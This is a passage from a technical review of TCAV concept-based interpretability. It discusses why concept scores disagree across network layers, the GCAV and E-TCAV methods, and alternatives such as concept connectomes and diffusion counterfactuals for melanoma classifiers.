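Nicolson and colleagues suggest that each layer's vector represents a different aspect of the concept. This fits their results, including the errors that remained after optimisation, but it is hard to distinguish from entanglement. If the "striped" vector represents fine parallel lines at one layer and patterned fur at another, one could describe the second vector as a different aspect of stripes or as a mixture of stripes and fur. Either way, the two scores measure sensitivity to different things. Comparing the concept's CAV with those of related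 concepts at each layer can reveal such a shift. If the "striped" CAV moves closer to the "fur" CAV at the layer where the score jumps, fur is a likely reason for the jump.

The type of classifier probably also contributes to the disagreement. *E-TCAV* attributes the commonly observed variability of TCAV scores to the usual SVM, and reports that using the difference of means instead gives steadier scores and better agreement among the last layers. This is plausible because unrelated variation can tilt a classifier's vector by a different amount at each layer. But the classifier can't be the whole explanation, because even with the difference of means, agreement still declined at layers further from the output.

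Refitting the "cross" vectors at the fourth and fifth layers with the difference of means, using the same pictures, would test how much the classifier matters. If "cross" then scored low for "solid red squares" at both layers, the original conflict would have come from the fitting. If it still scored high at the fourth layer, the conflict would have come from the example pictures or from how the network represents shapes.

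## Ways to deal with disagreement between layers

When layers disagree, users can test several and report every result, or they can change the method so that the layers agree. Testing several layers takes more computation and may not settle whether the network is sensitive to the concept. Making the layers agree gives one answer but may erase real differences between them.

### Testing several layers and reporting all of them

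Kim and colleagues, who introduced TCAV, fitted CAVs at every layer of GoogLeNet and at some layers of Inception V3. Later users haven't always tested several layers. Nicolson and colleagues list six papers on medical imaging and computer vision that could have benefited from checking whether layers agree. One is the skin cancer study on which they based their melanoma example.

One recommendation is to fit vectors at several layers, because each layer may represent a different aspect of the concept. A useful report gives the classifier's accuracy, the mean score, its spread across runs and the null score for each layer. An average over layers can't replace these figures. If a concept scores 0.9 at four layers and 0.1 at four others, the average is 0.5, which looks like no effect even though the concept has a fairly consistent effect at every layer.

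The main drawback of testing many layers is the extra computation. Most of it goes into fitting vectors, since one backward pass provides the gradients for every layer. Thirty CAVs at each of eight layers make 240 vectors per concept. Nicolson and colleagues considered it infeasible to test every layer of a ResNet-50, but computation is much less of an obstacle with the difference of means, which Schmalwasser and colleagues found to be dozens of times faster than an SVM.

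They also argue that agreement between layers justifies more confidence, because it amounts to passing the significance test repeatedly. It should raise confidence only slightly, because the vectors all come from the same pictures, so agreement across eight layers is much weaker evidence than passing eight independent tests.

### Deciding which layers to include

Nicolson and colleagues kept only vectors whose classifiers were at least 90% accurate on held-out pictures, since a score means little if the layer doesn't represent the concept. That threshold is hard to meet outside tidy datasets. In their melanoma example, it would have ruled out the medical concepts and most or all of the confounders, whose vectors they judged suitable anyway. Users should list the layers their threshold excludes, because otherwise the remaining scores will look more complete than they are.

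Among the layers that pass, Nicolson and colleagues prefer late ones because early activations may contain more information that is irrelevant to the output, and later layers can represent more complex concepts. In the ResNet-50, they tested the eight blocks from layer 3.0 to layer 4.1, but not the last block, 4.2, where each CAV's score is exactly 0 or 1.

Late layers are a sensible default for objects and complicated textures, but a worse choice for concepts tied to a position, such as dark corners, which classifiers detected less accurately in layers nearer the output. A vector from a late layer can also miss part of a concept's effect, as in the small network with two activations per layer, where the layer 1 score was better.

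### Fixing the layers before seeing the scores

A user who tests many layers may be tempted to report the most striking one. If eight layers had normally distributed scores with the same mean and spread as the ordinary scores for "dotted" on the class "zebra" in GoogLeNet, the highest would be about 0.77 on average and the lowest about 0.15, and the user could report either one. The t-test offers little protection, because a real difference between layers will pass it.

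The remedy is to choose the layers and the decision rule in advance. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, wrote their rules into the code before each run. To test TCAV, they paired skin pictures that differed greatly in one concept, such as pigmentation, but little in six others, and trained a network to tell the two groups apart. They trained 16 networks this way, knowing which concept TCAV should identify in each. TCAV passed if that concept had the highest mean score, significantly different from that of random vectors, in at least six of eight settings.

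It passed for 11 of the 16 networks and failed for all four vision transformers. The researchers couldn't pick the settings that worked, so this result is more credible than a selected success. They also ran TCAV on a network trained with shuffled melanoma labels, which gave it nothing useful to learn. Its largest effect was still 83% of the typical value for real melanoma classifiers, above the preset limit of 25%. This can easily happen because TCAV ignores the size of a network's responses. A fixed rule prevents selective reporting but doesn't correct the TCAV score.

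### How GCAV builds one vector for all layers

He et al. try to remove the need to choose a layer. Their global concept activation vector (GCAV) method combines the CAVs of many layers into one representation, then converts it back into a vector for each layer. They start from ordinary classifier-based CAVs and train the rest of the system in three stages.

The first stage brings the vectors to a common size, because layers have different numbers of activations. Each layer gets an autoencoder, a pair of small networks in which an encoder compresses the CAV into a shorter list and a decoder rebuilds it. Training minimises

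reconstruction loss = 1 − cosine(original CAV, rebuilt CAV)

The shorter list has 4,096 numbers, or 2,048 for ResNet50V2 because memory was limited. The lists are now the same length but not yet comparable, because each autoencoder can arrange its numbers differently.

The second stage aligns them by contrastive learning, which pulls matching items together and pushes others apart. Another network transforms the compressed vectors. A matching pair is the same concept at two layers, such as "striped" early and "striped" late. The vectors to push away come from the same layer and have random pictures on both sides. The loss is

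alignment loss = −log [ e^(p/τ) / (e^(p/τ) + Σ e^(n/τ)) ]

Here p is the cosine similarity of the matching pair, each n is the similarity to one random vector, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences. With ten random vectors at a similarity of 0.1 and τ set to 0.1 for illustration, a matching pair with a similarity of 0.2 has a loss of 1.54. Raising its similarity to 0.6 cuts the loss to 0.07. A second term, with three times the weight, penalises the network for turning a compressed vector away from its original direction.

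The third stage fuses the layers using attention, the mechanism in transformers that mixes several items with weights calculated from the items themselves. Each layer's vector becomes a mixture of all of them, and the average of these mixtures, after a final linear step, is the GCAV. The decoders from the first stage turn it into one vector per layer, and ordinary TCAV scoring gives a score s at each of the L layers. The fusion loss is

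fusion loss = 3 × variance(s₁, …, s_L) + mean over layers of [1 − cosine(decoded vector, layer's own vector)]

The first term penalises differences between the layers' scores. The second keeps each decoded vector close to the one the layer would otherwise have. A count of positive sensitivities provides no gradient for training, so He and colleagues replace it with an S-shaped curve that becomes steeper as training proceeds.

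They train the stages one after another because the goals conflict. If alignment began while the autoencoders were still learning, the compressed vectors could become alike before they had captured what each layer represents.

### What changed in three networks

He and colleagues tested three concepts for each of three classes in each network. The standard deviation between layers fell in all 27 cases. These are the averages:

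| Network | Ordinary TCAV | GCAV |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The largest proportional fall was for "dotted" on "zebra" in GoogLeNet, from 0.218 to 0.019, or 91%. The smallest was for "zigzagged" on "zebra" in ResNet50V2, from 0.051 to 0.049. With 500 pictures per concept, the falls were more modest, from 0.176 to 0.098 for "car" on "cab" and from 0.132 to 0.102 for "bird" on "robin".

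They also used Visual-TCAV to map where GoogLeNet detects a concept, combining the maps from all layers. With ordinary vectors, the map for "striped" included parts of the sky and surroundings, while the GCAV map concentrated on the zebra's body. Maps for cobwebs and honeycombs improved in the same way. The evidence is three example images, with no measurement such as how much of each map falls inside the object's outline. A map also shows only where the vector responds, so it can't confirm that the sensitivity has the right sign.

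For a robustness test, they used Brown and Kvinge's method to alter the "dotted" pictures so that their activations at one GoogLeNet layer, mixed5a, resembled those of "striped". The scores for "zebra" changed as follows:

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV, mixed5a | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| TCAV, mean over layers | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GCAV, mixed5a | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| GCAV, mean over layers | 0.37 | 0.53 |

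GCAV's score moved about half as far on average, but its mean still crossed 0.5, which reversed the apparent direction of the effect. The attack was also designed for ordinary CAVs at a single layer. Someone who knew that the target was GCAV could alter the pictures to shift the fused vector instead, and He and colleagues didn't test this. Their test covered only one concept in one network, so it is weak evidence that the method is robust.

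### Whether steadier scores are better scores

There are good reasons to combine layers into a single vector. Most users want to know about the network as a whole, and a rule for choosing layers in one network may not suit another with a different depth or design. Some disagreement is clearly unwanted, as at GoogLeNet's mixed4e layer, where every texture scored high for "zebra", and combining layers can dilute such results. A single result also prevents users from picking the layer with the most favourable score.

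But low variance was a training goal, so reaching it is weak evidence that the scores are right. In He and colleagues' experiments, the scores for "striped" on "zebra" in GoogLeNet had a standard deviation of 0.042 when the variance penalty was weighted three times as heavily as the similarity penalty. With equal weights it was 0.172, and with the weights reversed it was 0.192, about the same as ordinary TCAV's 0.185. Aligning and fusing the vectors therefore did little to steady the scores unless the variance penalty was strong.

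Removing the similarity penalties made the scores collapse to about 0.5 at every layer. The layers then agreed almost perfectly, but the scores contained no information about stripes. He et al. kept the penalties for this reason, but a penalty on the angle between vectors does little to protect a score that depends on signs.

Suppose that all zebra photographs have the same gradient at one layer and that the cosine between this gradient and the CAV is 0.02, so the score is 1. Turning the CAV 2.3 degrees away from the gradient changes the cosine to −0.02 and the score to 0, while the similarity penalty at that layer rises by only 0.0008. If the other seven layers already scored 0, this turn would reduce the variance of the scores across all eight layers from 0.11 to 0. Training can easily produce such turns because the variance penalty uses the gradients of the class under test.

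Using the gradients this way means that GCAV's scores are no longer an independent measurement. Ordinary TCAV fits the vector for "striped" without using the network's response to zebras, then measures that response. GCAV adjusts the vector partly according to the zebra scores it produces.

The small network with two activations per layer shows how real information can disappear. Its scores were 1/3 at layer 1 and 1 at layer 2, and the concept in fact counted against the class for two of the three inputs. The table applies GCAV's fusion loss to three choices of vectors:

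| Vectors | Layer 1 score | Layer 2 score | Variance term | Similarity term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both unchanged at (1, 0) | 1/3 | 1 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Layer 2 turned to (1, 0.34) | 1/3 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.027 | 0.110 |
| Layer 1 turned to (1, −0.7) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The second row corrects the layer that was wrong, so both scores point in the right direction. The third row has a lower loss, but it makes both layers agree on the wrong answer. GCAV must produce its vectors from one shared representation, so it wouldn't necessarily arrive at this pair despite the lower loss.

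On real networks, a fairer comparison is with the plain average of the ordinary scores, which also gives one number per concept. The next table shows how far the expected concept leads the higher-scoring of the two others, first with averaged TCAV scores and then with averaged GCAV scores:

| Class and expected concept | GoogLeNet | ResNet50V2 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider web, cobwebbed | 0.31 → 0.34 | 0.06 → 0.14 | 0.18 → 0.17 |
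| Zebra, striped | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.02 → 0.00 | −0.02 → −0.03 |
| Honeycomb, honeycombed | 0.26 → 0.32 | 0.13 → 0.12 | 0.10 → 0.00 |

GCAV increased the lead for all three classes in GoogLeNet, but in only one of the six other cases. For zebras in MobileNetV2, "zigzagged" scored 0.628 and "striped" 0.600. Ordinary TCAV ranked them in the same order, but GCAV's smaller spread between layers makes that order look more certain. For honeycombs in the same network, "honeycombed" fell to 0.511, barely above "stratified" at 0.508. He et al. claim that GCAV suppresses irrelevant concepts, but their results outside GoogLeNet mostly don't support this.

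"Zigzagged" may be partly relevant, since a zigzag pattern is made of bent stripes. Another possible explanation is that the alignment stage pushes "striped" away from random vectors but never from "zigzagged" or "dotted", so little in the training separates related textures. Using the other concepts as additional contrasts would be an obvious change to try.

None of He and colleagues' experiments tests GCAV on a case where the correct answer is known. One useful test would apply GCAV to the Elements network with the conflicting scores for "cross". Another would apply it to a set of images that share no concept. If those scores were also consistent across layers and well away from 0.5, consistency would not be evidence of a real concept. No independent replication of GCAV seems to have appeared by October 2026.

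### Using the penultimate layer as a stand-in

*E-TCAV* recommends using the penultimate layer's score for any of the last five layers. The penultimate layer usually comes just after the network has averaged its feature maps. Nicolson and colleagues exclude this kind of layer, but the sensitivity there is the same for every input, so the user needs no zebra photographs. In *E-TCAV*'s tests, this method reduced running time by 13% to 32%.

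Part of the method is to replace the SVM with the difference of means, and the evidence for this step is encouraging. In one test, networks classified people's hair as blonde or not. Over 99% of the blonde people in the data wore no necktie, so "necktie" should count towards "not blonde". With the difference of means, "necktie" scored 1.000 at all 15 layers tested in three networks. With an SVM, it scored 0.452 at one layer of a DenseNet and 1.000 at the next. That conflict came from how the vectors were fitted, and a better fit removed it without optimizing for agreement between layers.

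The case for the stand-in itself is weaker. These are the agreement figures for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the concept was "stripes" and the classes were animals:

| Layer | Difference of means | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| 4.1 | 0.662 | 0.932 |
| 4.0 | 0.631 | 0.795 |
| 3.5 | 0.352 | 0.540 |
| 3.4 | 0.244 | 0.443 |

Layer 4.2 agrees perfectly with the penultimate layer because only averaging separates them. Taking the difference of means before or after averaging gives the same result, so the two sensitivities must have the same sign. Layer 4.1 is the first layer where agreement isn't guaranteed and so counts as evidence. At layer 3.5, still within the recommended five, agreement is only 0.352. The scores differ by 0.65 on average, so a score from the penultimate layer would badly misrepresent layer 3.5.

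*E-TCAV* recommends the SVM for ImageNet because it gives higher agreement between layers. This is a milder form of GCAV's problem, since choosing a vector for its agreement doesn't show that the vector is right. The stand-in is reasonable for a quick check of a network's last block, once the user has confirmed on a few concepts that the neighbouring layers agree.

### Tracing a concept from layer to layer

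Other methods keep a separate vector at each layer and study how the layers relate. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, map how concepts at one layer contribute to concepts at later ones. They divide pictures of a class into segments, group segments with similar activations, and treat each group as a concept. They then fit a CAV v for an earlier concept and calculate

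S = gradient of ‖f(a) − q‖ · v

Here f maps the earlier activations a to the later layer, and q is the centre of a later concept's group. A negative S means a small step towards the earlier concept brings the later activations closer to q. In one network's map for the class "tow truck", wheels and asphalt at the eighth convolutional layer contributed to "wheel on the road" at the ninth.

This could explain a conflict between layers that GCAV would smooth out. For the ResNet-50 in which "striped" suddenly favoured "leopard" at layer 4.1, a user could test whether the earlier "striped" vector leads to the later one or to something like patterned fur. The method finds its own concepts, so a user would have to adapt it to use labelled examples. The resulting map is also harder to read than a single score.

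For language models, *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) finds directions for a concept at each layer, uses them to steer the model's output, and combines features from many layers into one detector. The layers can contribute different information without having to agree, and labelled examples can show whether the detector works. But it doesn't replace a TCAV score, because it detects a concept rather than measuring how much an output depends on it.

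### Changing the picture instead

A user can avoid choosing a layer by changing the concept in the picture and measuring how the network's output changes. Rahman and colleagues did this with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, which had a separate control for each of seven skin-lesion concepts. They raised one control from 0 to 1, kept the rest fixed, and measured the change in the classifier's logit. This method identified the trained concept in all 16 networks with known answers, while TCAV did so in 11.

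The same model supplied the labels for those 16 networks and for the generator's training pictures, which could have favoured the generator. So the researchers built 12 more networks using labels from a separate model. The method passed on all 12, though they didn't run TCAV on these.

Its weakness is that a control can change more than its own concept. Raising "pigmentation" increased a separate model's measure of pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, but it increased the measure of blue-whitish veil, another sign of melanoma, by 7.2. A rise in the melanoma logit could therefore come from either change. Generated pictures have the same entanglement problem as CAVs, though people can look at the pictures and see some of what changed.
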